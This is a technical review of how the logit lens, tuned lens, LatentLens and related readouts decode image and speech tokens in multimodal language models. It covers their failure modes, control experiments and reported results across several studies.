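The randomly initialised model trained on interleaved data scores no better than the others in the low group, so interleaving also appears insufficient by itself. However, this is a weak test of whether text training has to come first. Each model trained for 20,000 steps on batches of 32 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, which is at most about 1.3 billion tokens. The pretrained models had already been trained on far more text than that. A randomly initialised model trained for much longer might also develop decodable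 words.

The hardest result to explain is the fall in the score from 49.1% with two-thirds interleaved data to 2.7% with five-sixths. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that so much interleaving may change the training distribution too far, or leave too few examples of pure speech and pure text. Either could reduce decodability, but the drop is very abrupt. Each mixture has only one result, so an unlucky training run could also be the cause.

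Sternberg and colleagues report that all the models performed as expected on standard speech benchmarks, and that those without text pretraining or without interleaving did worse. This makes a failed training run less likely. It also raises the possibility that a model can benefit from interleaved data without its spoken words becoming readable with the logit lens. They compared these mixtures using only the logit lens, so the words might still be present in a form that doesn't match the unembedding matrix. A linear probe on the five-sixths model would show whether the words are missing or present in another form.

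### Training image tokens to decode correctly

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki dealt with the missing target by adding one. Their Logit Lens Loss penalises a model when the lens returns the wrong word at an image patch. Suppose a photograph contains a cat, with a box drawn around it. Let p(s) be the probability the lens gives "cat" at patch s in the last layer. The loss is the sum of two averages:

- over patches inside the box, the average of −log p(s)
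- over patches outside the box, the average of −log(1 − p(s))

The first term is small when the lens returns "cat" on the cat, and the second is small when it doesn't return "cat" elsewhere. The training objective is the usual next-token error plus half of this loss.

Training moves a hidden state towards the unembedding vector of the correct word and away from the average of all unembedding vectors, weighted by each word's current probability. In the earlier three-word toy model, h = (2, 1) gave "cat" a probability of 0.51. If "cat" is the correct word, one step of size 1, ignoring normalisation, moves h to (2.34, 0.66) and raises that probability to 0.62.

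Esmaeilkhani and Latecki fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without the new loss. They trained the connector and small additions to the language model's weights, but kept the image encoder and the unembedding matrix frozen. In the table, the RefCOCO score measures how well the thresholded lens readings overlap with an object described in words. POPE contains questions about whether an object is present, and VQAv2 contains general questions about images.

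| Test | Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With Logit Lens Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO overlap | LLaVA-1.5 | 59.4% | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| RefCOCO overlap | Qwen2.5-VL | 63.2% | 65.1% | 71.2% |
| POPE accuracy | LLaVA-1.5 | 86.2% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| POPE accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL | 86.8% | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| VQAv2 accuracy | LLaVA-1.5 | 78.8% | 78.9% | 79.0% |
| VQAv2 accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL | 80.5% | 80.6% | 80.9% |

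The new loss considerably improves the lens readings, raises scores on questions about object presence by two to three points, and barely changes scores on general questions. It works best when applied to the last layer. For Qwen2.5-VL, applying it to layers 13 to 16 gives 91.4% on POPE, only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning.

The original models' overlap scores are surprisingly high, far above what Feucht and colleagues measured on two Qwen3-VL models, although the images and scoring methods differ. The high scores are also surprising because RefCOCO descriptions often pick out one of several similar objects, such as the man on the left, and image positions that come before the description can't reflect which man it means. The differences between training methods are therefore more useful here than the absolute scores.

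Some of the improvement on POPE may come from the boxes. The ordinary version learned from yes-or-no answers, while the other version also learned where each object was. Training the patches with the same boxes to match an arbitrary code for each object would show whether using the word itself helps.

We can't learn from a model trained this way whether image tokens become decodable without such training. Its training target is the lens reading itself, so finding "cat" on the cat shows that the training worked. Models with ordinary fine-tuning are more relevant to the original puzzle. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki measured the ratio of the score for an object's word inside its box to the average over the whole image. The new loss tripled this ratio, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't improve it. Ordinary fine-tuning did raise accuracy on POPE by about four points, so more next-token training can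 improve a model's answers without making its image tokens easier to decode.

### Which explanations remain

The location task and the speech model without interleaving show that text-trained weights do not make every input decodable. Both results fit the explanation that text pretraining provides the word-like states and later training makes the written output depend on what the image or speech positions contain. The speech evidence covers both parts of this explanation, though the training budget was small. The image evidence mostly covers the second part, because Krojer and colleagues always started from a pretrained language model.

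The effects of the connector and the shared weights have not been separated. LatentLens finds word-like states as soon as the connector's output arrives, whereas the logit lens usually finds them only after many text-trained layers. Switching off the feed-forward steps at image positions, with the connector's output unchanged, would show how much the logit lens's late readings depend on those layers. Repeating the location-task experiment with the logit lens would show whether captioning matters as much for its readings as for those of LatentLens.

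## Where does the logit lens fail on image and speech tokens?

The logit lens can miss information that the hidden state holds, or it can return a plausible word that the image or sound did not cause. A low score may mean that the lens missed the information or that the information was absent, and a high score may be partly due to such words. Each known cause of failure therefore needs its own check.

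### Early layers don't match the unembedding matrix

The unembedding matrix is trained to read the last layer's output, and training does not require earlier layers to use the same directions for the same content. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a paper on text models, describes the middle layers as using a rotated frame that doesn't match the matrix.

In the earlier three-word model, the hidden state (2, 1) gave "cat" the top score, with a probability of 0.51. Rotating this state by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2), and the scores become −1 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0.5 for "the". The lens now returns "dog" with a probability of 0.79, even though the rotation destroyed no information and rotating the vector back recovers "cat". So a high probability doesn't guarantee that the lens suits the layer.

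In one of the paper's examples, a text model completes a sentence about the "best of times" with "worst". The logit lens shows the step from "best" to "worst" only in the final layers, 9 to 11, and its output for earlier layers looks like noise. A tuned lens shows the step six layers earlier. LatentLens and the logit lens differ in a similar way in the lower layers of Krojer and colleagues' models.

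One way to check whether a layer's readings are meaningful is to measure how many of the returned tokens are rare. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in the early layers of text models, most top-ranked tokens lie outside the 1,000 most frequent ones, probably because tens of thousands of tokens do. In a vocabulary of 32,000, like LLaVA's, a token drawn at random would fall outside the 1,000 most frequent about 97% of the time. If a layer's readings have a similar share of rare tokens, they are probably close to arbitrary, even if a few happen to suit the picture.

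### The next word instead of the current one

The unembedding matrix fits the late layers best, but at text positions those layers predict the next token, and that prediction may already have replaced the content of the current position.

Krojer and colleagues show this with printed text in a model that combines OLMo-7B and CLIP. At a patch that LatentLens reads as "couch", the logit lens gives "so potato". At another patch it gives "Tomato", which is the next word in the picture. The "potato" reading makes both errors, missing the word on the patch and returning one that apparently isn't there. It also suggests that the hidden state encodes "couch", since "potato" would otherwise be an odd guess.

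"Tomato" is harder to explain. The language model may have predicted it, or it may have come from CLIP, because a patch's vector can include information from neighbouring patches. Printing the words in random order would distinguish these explanations. If the lens still returned the next word on the page, that word must have come from CLIP. If it returned likely continuations that aren't on the page, they would have to come from the language model.

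When the lens returns a predicted word instead of what the token represents, the error is harder to notice in a photograph because a patch has no next word. It is easier to find in speech, but harder to distinguish from a correct reading because the speaker often says the predicted word a moment later. In Billa's example from Ultravox, the lens returned "in July" after "House of Commons", and we can tell this was a prediction only because the speaker said something else. The lens has another problem in the last layers of interleaved speech models, where speech units replace words altogether.

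### Punctuation and small words crowd out content

Many image patches decode to a comma, a blank or a word such as "in". Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, attribute this to training that pushes image tokens too far towards directions shared by all text. They applied principal component analysis to the token vectors of captions from the pretraining data to find the directions along which the vectors vary most. The top few directions were nearly the same for several text datasets, so they treat these directions as a general feature of language that carries no information about a particular image.

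They then remove these directions from each image token v:

v′ = v − Σ ((v − m) · pᵢ) pᵢ

Here m is the average text vector, and the sum runs over the top k directions pᵢ, each of length 1. The fine-tuning experiments use k = 2.

The toy model shows why this can help. Suppose "the" has the vector (1, 1). For the hidden state (2, 1), it scores 3 and beats "cat", which scores 2. Now let the shared direction be that of "the", and let m be zero. The part of (2, 1) along that direction is (1.5, 1.5), and subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5). "Cat" now ranks first with a score of 0.5, followed by "the" with 0 and "dog" with −0.5.

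Saini and colleagues show the logit lens's top token for eleven patches from four images, at layers 26 to 28, before and after the removal. Before it, the top tokens were blanks or punctuation, "a", "in", "by", "and", the digit 1 and a special marker. Afterwards, ten were words such as "bench", "doorway", "deck" and "refrigerator", and the other was a stray symbol. The change is striking, but the examples were chosen, and the paper gives no success rate for a larger set of patches.

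The examples also show only the top token. In the toy model, "cat" led "dog" by one point both before and after the removal, so deleting "the" from the original list would also have put "cat" first. A useful comparison would skip punctuation and function words in the ordinary lens output and take the next word. If "bench" was already second behind a comma, removing the shared directions adds little. Removing the same number of random directions would show whether the choice of directions matters.

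For broader evidence, Saini and colleagues trained linear probes on the image tokens to recognise COCO's 80 object categories. The probes did better in every layer after the removal. Any linear classifier that works on the shortened vectors has an equivalent that works equally well on the originals, so the gain must come from something other than added information. It may come from less overfitting, or from later layers processing the altered vectors differently.

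The removal seems to leave most of what the model needs to describe an image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 52.8% to 45.6%, while the share of real objects mentioned fell from 77.9% to 75.1%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 35.2% to 29.8%, and the share of real objects mentioned barely changed.

Punctuation can also appear where there is no content to find. When Li and colleagues cut off LLaVA's image encoder after its first few layers, punctuation and blanks filled most of the token map. They also used these maps to answer yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, and accuracy stayed at chance, about 50%, until around encoder layer 12. The vectors from earlier layers probably held little about objects in a form that the connector could pass on. With the logit lens, a comma at a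 patch looks the same whether the content is missing or outranked by something else.

### Things that have no single token

The logit lens returns single vocabulary items, but many words are split into several. In the tokeniser that Krojer and colleagues used, "belfry" consists of "b", "elf" and "ry". For a picture of a church tower, the logit lens could return only one of these pieces, not the full word, and "elf" would look like a mistake. LatentLens can recover the full word because it stores the sentence in which the pieces occurred.

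Even a complete word can leave out much of what an image patch shows. Krojer and colleagues took 50 image tokens for which LatentLens had found a suitable word and compared each word alone with the phrase leading up to it (for example, "clocks" with "large stone tower with gold clocks"). The phrase described the patch better in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and was misleading in 8%.

Relations are similarly hard to capture in a single word. The vocabulary contains "left" and "behind", but a reader can't tell from either word alone which object is to the left of or behind the other. Many sounds also take a phrase to describe, such as "rock music" or "a door closing".

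Researchers could measure how much the vocabulary contributes to the lens's failures by comparing one-token names with equally common longer names. Sternberg et al. and Fan et al. score only the first token of a long name. This avoids some misses but can also produce false hits, because a token like "b" begins many unrelated words.

### Colours, comparisons and printed text

*Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the logit lens can detect hallucinations, meaning answers that the image doesn't support. It used HQH, a benchmark of short questions about images, with 500 questions in each category. The lens score for an answer is the highest probability that its tokens reach at any image patch in any layer. A low score should indicate a hallucination.

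They compared this with their own method, ContextualLens. ContextualLens averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens in a middle layer, takes the cosine similarity between that average and each image patch, and keeps the highest value. The table gives the mean average precision, which measures how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones. A random score does not always get 0.5, because the share of wrong answers differs between categories.

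| Question about | XComposer2: random | Logit lens | ContextualLens | Qwen2-VL: random | Logit lens | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.776 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.752 |
| Attribute | 0.796 | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.911 |
| Comparison | 0.576 | 0.580 | 0.623 | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.685 |
| Count | 0.856 | 0.898 | 0.885 | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.889 |
| Environment | 0.748 | 0.771 | 0.811 | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.682 |
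| Relation | 0.656 | 0.668 | 0.755 | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.655 |
| Printed text | 0.740 | 0.769 | 0.772 | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.871 |

The logit lens scores at most 0.056 above random. Phukan and colleagues single out attributes, comparisons and relations as categories where it is close to random, but its largest failure is with Qwen2-VL-7B on questions about the environment, where it scores far below random. Each score is based on 250 test questions, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

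Phukan and colleagues attribute the failures on printed text and actions to answers that are several tokens long, such as "Melrose Ave." For counts, they point out that a patch showing a car has little in common with the word "two". The probability the model gave its answer was a better guide to counts than either lens, with scores of 0.946 and 0.956.

The main example for attributes is a question about hair colour, which the model wrongly answers with "Green". The logit lens supports this answer because someone in the picture wears a green jacket. "Green" is a correct reading at the jacket, but taking the highest value over the whole image discards the location, so the jacket's colour counts as evidence about the hair.

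*Encoded but Unused* shows that the logit lens does better on attributes when the score takes location into account, using only the patches inside a box around the object. Each patch's score is the share of rival words that rank below the right one. If the object is yellow, and the lens ranks "green" 700th, "yellow" 900th, "red" 1,500th and "blue" 4,000th, the score is 2/3, although no colour is near the top. A small classifier then combines the scores from all layers, because the best layer varies with the model and the attribute.

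On more than 6,000 photographs, with questions about colour, material and shape, this method beat linear probes and the highest-probability rule. The highest-probability rule used the same boxes, so location alone doesn't explain the gain. Combined with a second test for whether the object is present, the method reached an AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The hidden states therefore contain attribute information that the unembedding matrix can recover, but someone has to supply the box and the list of rival words.

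Relations and comparisons remain untested in this way. Mirroring each picture would be a simple check, because it swaps left and right but keeps the same objects. If the lens picks up the relation, mirroring should change whether "left" or "right" ranks higher.

ContextualLens needs an answer to compare with the patches, so it can't name the content of an unknown patch. Phukan and colleagues chose its layers on 250 validation questions per category, but this tuning explains little of its advantage over the logit lens on XComposer2, where layers chosen on the other categories worked nearly as well, except on printed text. That advantage doesn't carry over to every task. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for finding wrongly named objects in captions written by six models. The average AUC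 was 0.762 for the logit-lens score and 0.732 for ContextualLens, whose AUC ranged from 0.867 on InstructBLIP-7B to 0.539 on Gemma-4-E4B. The position of the word in the caption scored 0.797 without using the image, because models tend to name absent objects late in a caption.

### Does the length of image tokens explain wrong words?

The vectors for image tokens can be ten to a hundred times longer than those for text tokens, so their length is an obvious possible reason for the logit lens to fail on them. In Krojer and colleagues' models, the longest image token vectors have a length of about 1,000 with OLMo-7B and more than 100,000 with some versions built on Llama-3-8B or Qwen2-7B.

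Length by itself can't change the top word. Suppose that every dimension of a hidden state h is c times too large, with c positive. A common form of the normalisation step divides the vector by the root of its mean squared value, apart from fixed weights, and the factor cancels:

norm(c · h) = c · h / √(mean of (c · h)²) = h / √(mean of h²) = norm(h)

With the normalisation, multiplying a vector by a positive number c doesn't change the scores or probabilities, apart from the negligible effect of a constant that models add to prevent division by zero. Without it, every score is multiplied by c, so the ranking doesn't change but the probabilities do. In the toy model, multiplying (2, 1) by 10 gives scores of 20, 10 and 15. "Cat" still ranks first, but its probability rises from 0.51 to 0.99. A researcher who skips the normalisation and treats high probabilities as evidence would therefore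 favour long vectors.

The argument fails if only a few dimensions are too large. Multiplying just the second dimension of (2, 1) by 10 gives (2, 10), which makes "dog" the top word. Krojer and colleagues checked for such outliers in the longest image token from each of their nine models. In every case, the values followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution over all 3,584 to 4,096 dimensions, and no small group of dimensions accounted for the vector's length. They checked only one token per model, though, and the result doesn't show that the vector is an enlarged copy of a state the lens could read, since a long vector can point in any direction.

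Length could still matter indirectly. Each layer normalises its input vector before computing what to add to it, so a longer vector doesn't receive a longer addition. An addition of length 1, at right angles to the vector, turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees but a vector of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees. Image tokens with very long vectors might reach the last layers without turning far enough towards the directions that correspond to words in the unembedding matrix.

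The evidence that shorter image tokens make the late layers easier to read is mixed. Of the three language models, OLMo-7B has the shortest image tokens and the most readable late layers. But with Qwen2-7B, the encoder DINOv2 produces longer image tokens than SigLIP, and the logit lens improves in the late layers only with DINOv2. Shortening the image tokens before they enter the language model and then reading the late layers again would test this indirect effect.

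### Controls for each kind of error

Researchers need a second way to read the same hidden states to catch information the logit lens misses. A linear probe or LatentLens may work where the logit lens returns noise. Researchers can also apply the logit lens to text tokens in the same layer. If it fails there too, the problem is not specific to images or sound. For audio, they have to check every position of a sound, because the right word often appears at only a few of them.

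Other controls test whether the input caused a word by keeping the expected word the same and changing the input. One such control shuffles the images and looks for the objects of one photograph in the hidden states of another. Any matches that remain come from words that the lens returns for most pictures. Chen and colleagues instead replaced the photographs with a plain grey image and kept the original captions. The logit-lens score for LLaVA-1.5-13B fell to chance or below, so it depended on the picture, while two attention-based scores hardly changed. A grey image is an easier test to pass than another photograph, because it contains no objects that could produce similar words.

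Swapped audio works the same way. Fan and colleagues' results for the middle layers of Qwen3-Omni showed that a different recording of the same kind is a stricter control than silence.

Hiding part of the input can show where a word comes from. *Same Attention, Different Truths* applied the lens to the image regions that receive the most attention when a model names an object. Regions for real objects decoded to the object's name, while those for hallucinated objects did not. Masking the region removed some hallucinations, which suggests that something in it resembled the object. Others persisted, which suggests that they came from the rest of the scene or from associations the model had learned. The same masking could test a lens reading, because if a patch still decodes to an object's name after the object is masked, the word must come from another source.

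A lens that often returns "the" will match many transcripts by chance, so common words need a separate control. Sternberg and colleagues used frequency-matched words, which control for this but not for a general preference for words on the right topic. Comparing the correct word with other words from the same category, as *Encoded but Unused* does with colour words, is a harder test.

An untrained connector gives a baseline for the whole procedure, including the judge. The language model hasn't learned to use its vectors, so any words the judge accepts are mostly due to chance or a lenient judge. The closest figure is the 12% that LatentLens scored on Krojer and colleagues' connector after 100 training steps. They didn't measure the same baseline for the logit lens, which averaged only about 7% on fully trained models that combine Llama-3-8B with SigLIP or DINOv2. Its few successes on those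 models may be no better than chance.

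## Does a tuned lens read these tokens better?

A tuned lens corrects each layer's hidden states before decoding them, and is the usual remedy when those states don't fit the unembedding matrix. In what appears to be the only direct test on image tokens, it slightly raised the share of interpretable tokens in one model and lowered it in three others. This is probably because the correction is trained to match the last layer's output, which is a sensible target for text but a doubtful one for image patches or speech.

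### A correction for each layer

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, developed the method for text models. For a hidden state h in layer l, the tuned lens first computes

h′ = h + W_l · h + b_l

and then decodes h′ as the logit lens would. Each layer has its own square matrix W_l and vector b_l, and the model's weights don't change.

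The logit lens decodes a state as if the remaining layers added nothing. Their average addition may be far from zero, and b_l can correct for that. W_l can correct for differences in direction between layers. In the earlier toy model, a rotation turned (2, 1) into (−1, 2), and the logit lens returned "dog" instead of "cat". If W has the rows (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), then W · h is (3, −1). Adding this to h gives (2, 1), so "cat" ranks first again.

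To find W_l and b_l, Belrose and colleagues run text through the model and compare the lens's probabilities, q, with the last layer's probabilities at the same position, p. They minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over every vocabulary item v and is zero only if the distributions are identical. W_l and b_l start at zero, so training starts from the logit lens. Training needs no labels because the target is the model's own output. Belrose and colleagues chose this target because a lens trained on correct answers might learn to work out things that the model has not.

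On text, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens, even in models such as BLOOM, where the logit lens often returns the input token. It was also much less biased towards particular words than the logit lens, whose bias was four or five bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

Belrose and colleagues thought the method would probably work for other modalities too, but they tested only language models.

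### One small gain and three losses

Krojer and colleagues trained tuned lenses only on image positions, using about 1.15 million image tokens from 2,000 captioned images. They chose the three model pairs where the logit lens had done worst and the one where it had done best. The table shows the share of interpretable tokens, averaged over layers and scored by the same GPT-5 judge as before.

| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Change in points |
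|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B + SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | +1.8 |
| Llama-3-8B + DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2-7B + SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | −3.4 |
| OLMo-7B + CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | −9.1 |

The hidden states are not empty, since LatentLens scores between 62% and 77% on the same pairs.

The first two changes are too small to mean much. Krojer and colleagues' main evaluation uses 100 patches at nine layers, or 900 readings per model. If they scored the tuned lens the same way, the gain of 1.8 points is about 16 readings, and the loss of 0.8 points is about seven.

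The result for OLMo-7B with CLIP is much clearer. The tuned lens slightly improved scores at the early layers, where the logit lens was weak, but it scored 31 to 44 points lower than the logit lens at layers 24 to 31, where the logit lens worked. If three of the nine layers fall in that range, the other six must have gained about four to six points each to produce the overall loss of 9.1. Krojer and colleagues don't offer a cause, but they note that they had tried to prevent such a collapse by starting each correction at zero and adding a penalty that pulls it back towards zero.

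### Imitating an output that names nothing

The tuned lens's training target could explain the collapse, although this is an inference from the method and nobody seems to have tested it. The lens learns to reproduce the last layer's output. The model's training directly shapes that output at text positions, but Esmaeilkhani and Latecki showed that it does not do so at image positions, so nothing requires the output there to name the patch's contents.

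An invented example with a vocabulary of three words shows the consequence. Suppose that the logit lens can tell a cat patch from a dog patch in layer 24, but the last layer gives the same output for both:

| Patch | Reading | "cat" | "dog" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Logit lens, layer 24 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Dog | Logit lens, layer 24 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Either | Last layer's output | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
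| Either | Perfect tuned lens, layer 24 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

For the cat patch, the KL divergence of the logit-lens reading from the last layer's output is

0.1 · ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.3) ≈ −0.18 + 0 + 0.78 ≈ 0.61

The dog patch gives the same value. Training treats these two useful readings as errors of 0.61 and removes them. The perfect tuned lens has an error of zero and returns "the" for both patches, although the hidden states in layer 24 still differ.

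Real outputs would differ between patches, but the tuned lens may not preserve small differences. The formula weights each word by its probability in the last layer, so if "cat" has a probability of 0.001 there, getting "cat" wrong adds very little to the loss. The loss depends mostly on how well the lens matches the commas and small words that hold most of the probability.

In the early layers, a hidden state may not contain enough information to predict the last layer's output. A tuned lens then minimizes its average error by returning an average of the possible outputs. This happens on text too, where *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that a tuned lens on early layers mostly returns one of the ten most frequent tokens in the language. Readings at text positions become more specific with depth because the last layer's output there is specific, but readings at image positions might never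 do so.

### Does the explanation fit all four models?

If the tuned lens made every layer imitate the last one well, every layer would score about the same as the last layer's output. Suppose that this output is interpretable at about a quarter of the image positions in OLMo-7B with CLIP. Imitation would then raise scores in the early layers, where the logit lens scores below 25%, and lower them in the late layers, where it reaches 60–80% in the OLMo models. Krojer and colleagues found this pattern, and the tuned lens averaged 25.2%. In the other three pairs, the logit lens finds little even in the late layers, so the last layer's output probably contains little worth imitating.

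This explanation is untested, because no published figure shows how interpretable the last layer's output is in these models. OLMo-7B has 32 layers, so a state from layer 31, counting the input as layer 0, has only one more layer to pass through. For imitation to cause the fall there, that single layer would have to replace many sensible words with irrelevant ones. This is possible, because the last layer of a text model finishes choosing the next token, and Belrose and colleagues found that hidden states often change sharply there, but it is a large change to attribute to one layer without measuring it. An easy test would be to run the judge on the last layer's output. A score near 25% would support the explanation, and a score near 70% would rule it out.

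An output can also be informative even if it was never trained to name anything. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, Li and colleagues found object names most often in the last layer. A tuned lens trained on that model would have a much better target and might well improve readings of the middle layers. The argument therefore applies only to some models.

Too little training is a rival explanation. Belrose and colleagues trained on about 65.5 million tokens (250 steps of 262,144), 57 times as many as Krojer and colleagues' 1.15 million. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, each matrix W_l has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers. Because neighbouring patches of an image also resemble each other, 2,000 images may be too few to set those numbers well.

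Too little training could explain why the tuned lens barely changed the results for Llama-3, because a tuned lens whose correction is still close to zero is almost the same as a logit lens. It doesn't explain a fall of 31 to 44 points, which requires a large correction. Overfitting to the 2,000 images or unstable training could have caused one. Krojer and colleagues don't report how small the KL divergence became, which would show whether the problem was the training or its target. The target would be the problem if, on new images, the tuned lens matched the last layer better than the logit lens did but still returned less relevant words. If it matched the last layer worse than the logit lens did, the problem would be the training.

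Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's models would allow a more direct experiment. Their Logit Lens Loss trains the last layer to return "cat" at a patch showing a cat, so a tuned lens would be trained to match an informative output. If the explanation is right, a tuned lens should find object names in earlier layers of a model trained with this loss, and do much worse on the same model with ordinary fine-tuning.

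### A similar effect in multilingual text models

Text models offer some indirect evidence that a tuned lens can hide what an intermediate layer holds. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared ways of telling which language a multilingual model uses internally. In tests where the model translated between two languages other than English, the logit lens gave considerable probability to English words in the later layers, while the tuned lens moved probability towards the languages in the task. They suggest that the tuned lens may partly collapse the intermediate evidence into the language of the final output.

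Their third method doesn't use the unembedding matrix. It checks which language's typical hidden states a given state resembles. On exam questions in many languages, its results also favoured the task's languages over English. Some of the English may therefore be an artefact of the logit lens, in which case removing it made the tuned lens more accurate. Disagreement between the two lenses doesn't show which one is wrong, and the Chinese words that the logit lens gives for sounds in Qwen models could also be artefacts.

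### Speech positions have a worse target

The argument about the target is stronger for interleaved speech models, because their last layer does have a trained target at speech positions, usually the next speech unit. A tuned lens trained at these positions would learn to return speech units even from the middle layers, where Sternberg and colleagues found mostly text with the logit lens. If the last layer gives speech units 99% of the probability, a tuned lens that matches it exactly leaves 1% for all of the roughly 128,000 text tokens. The spoken word could still be the highest-ranked text token, but it would be unlikely to rank near the top of the full vocabulary.

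Such a lens would fail even where it couldn't predict the right speech unit, because it would then output an average over common units, which is no closer to a word. Removing the speech units from the comparison wouldn't help much, because the last layer is trained to give text tokens low scores at these positions, but not to score the spoken word above other text tokens. The tuned lens could still show how early the model reaches its final prediction of the next speech unit. For implicit transcription, the untuned lens is the better choice because it doesn't learn to match the last layer.

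In models with continuous audio, the likely result of using a tuned lens depends on what the last layer predicts at audio positions. If Ultravox's last layers continue the sentence instead of transcribing it, a tuned lens would probably return continuations from earlier layers too. PersonaPlex would be an extreme case, because a tuned lens trained on its text output would learn to return padding at the positions where Chang and colleagues found words from the user's sentence.

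### Lenses with other targets

No study has directly tested these predictions for speech. Krojer and colleagues' study seems to be the only published one that trained a tuned lens on image or audio positions, so the evidence is limited to its four model pairs.

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes the nearest case in audio, a set of affine maps from the layers of speech encoders to Whisper's vocabulary. The maps were trained on 140,000 pairs of a cut-off recording and the next token in its transcript, whereas a tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final output. Deeper layers generally predicted the next token slightly better, except in WavLM-large. A transcript target stays informative whatever the model's last layer produces. But it also means the maps can learn associations that the model itself doesn't make, which Belrose and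 colleagues wanted to avoid, so they are closer to linear probes than to a tuned lens.

Another option is to train a tuned lens on text and apply it to image positions. Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained on LLaMA-13B transferred well to Vicuna-13B, a version fine-tuned for chat. In Krojer and colleagues' models the language model is frozen, so a lens trained on that same model would only have to transfer from text to images.

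That step may be the harder one. Image tokens mostly keep their direction into the middle layers, whereas a text token's cosine similarity to its input vector often falls below 0.4 by layer 4. A matrix that undoes this change in text tokens could distort an image token that has hardly changed. The vector b_l would hardly affect image tokens, because it is sized for text tokens and image token vectors are much longer.

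A third approach, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a hidden state would affect the words the model produces at that position or later, averaged over many inputs. An informal test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, used 39 images and found no advantage over the plain logit lens at image tokens. The names of visible objects had a median rank of 16 with the Jacobian lens and about 11 with the logit lens.

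## What do other readouts find where the logit lens sees little?

The logit lens and the tuned lens both end with the unembedding matrix, so their results depend on what that matrix can decode. In the early layers of Krojer and colleagues' own models, the logit lens finds few relevant words for image tokens. When they compare the same hidden states with stored hidden states of words in sentences, instead of with the unembedding matrix, most image tokens get a relevant word in every layer.

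### Where the reference vectors come from

Most readouts fit the scheme introduced at the start and differ mainly in where their reference vectors come from.

| Readout | Reference vectors | Similarity | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-embedding lens | the model's input vector for each vocabulary item | cosine | vocabulary items |
| Logit lens | the unembedding vector for each item | inner product | vocabulary items |
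| Jacobian lens | unembedding vectors adjusted for each layer | inner product | vocabulary items |
| LatentLens | hidden states of words in real sentences | cosine | a word and the phrase before it |
| Linear probe | one vector per label, learned from labelled examples | inner product plus a constant | the labels used in training |

Krojer and colleagues point out that the input-embedding lens and the logit lens resemble linear probes whose weights come ready-made from the model.

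The input-embedding lens is the older readout that Ògúnrèmí and colleagues used on speech connectors. It suits layer 0, where image tokens and word vectors enter the model side by side. Krojer and colleagues found that how much it finds there depends on the language model, although they had started from the common assumption that it would find little. With OLMo-7B, the lens makes 34–62% of image tokens interpretable from the input layer onward. With Llama-3-8B the range is 20–50%, and with Qwen2-7B it stays below 20%. Even in OLMo-7B with CLIP, where many of the words made sense, the cosine similarities were only about 0.07 to 0.15.

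### How LatentLens works

LatentLens replaces these fixed word vectors with hidden states from text that the same language model has processed:

1. Krojer and colleagues took 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people described individual regions. A typical one is "the door of a pickup truck".
2. They ran each description through the language model as ordinary text and saved the hidden states of its tokens at eight layers, from layer 1 to the layer just before the end. To save memory, they kept at most 20 occurrences of each vocabulary item per layer. This left about 2.5 million vectors for 26,862 items.
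3. They then ran an image through the multimodal model and took the hidden state of one image token at the layer of interest.
4. They computed its cosine similarity to every stored vector, including those from other layers, and kept the five best matches.
5. For each match, LatentLens returns the word together with the text that led up to it.

The causal mask prevents text after the word from affecting the stored vector. If the best match is "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", the vector can reflect the tower and the gold as well as the clocks.

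The earlier toy model shows why this can work where the logit lens fails. In it, a rotation in a middle layer turned the state for "cat" into (−1, 2), which the logit lens read as "dog". Text passes through the same layer, so its states undergo the same rotation. If the stored states at that layer are (−0.8, 2) for "cat" and (−2, 1) for "dog", the cosine similarity to (−1, 2) is 0.80 for "dog" and above 0.99 for "cat", so LatentLens returns "cat" without learning a correction.

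Building the store takes about two hours of GPU computation for each language model, and the store takes up 26 GB. Once it is built, a search takes about 29 milliseconds per image.

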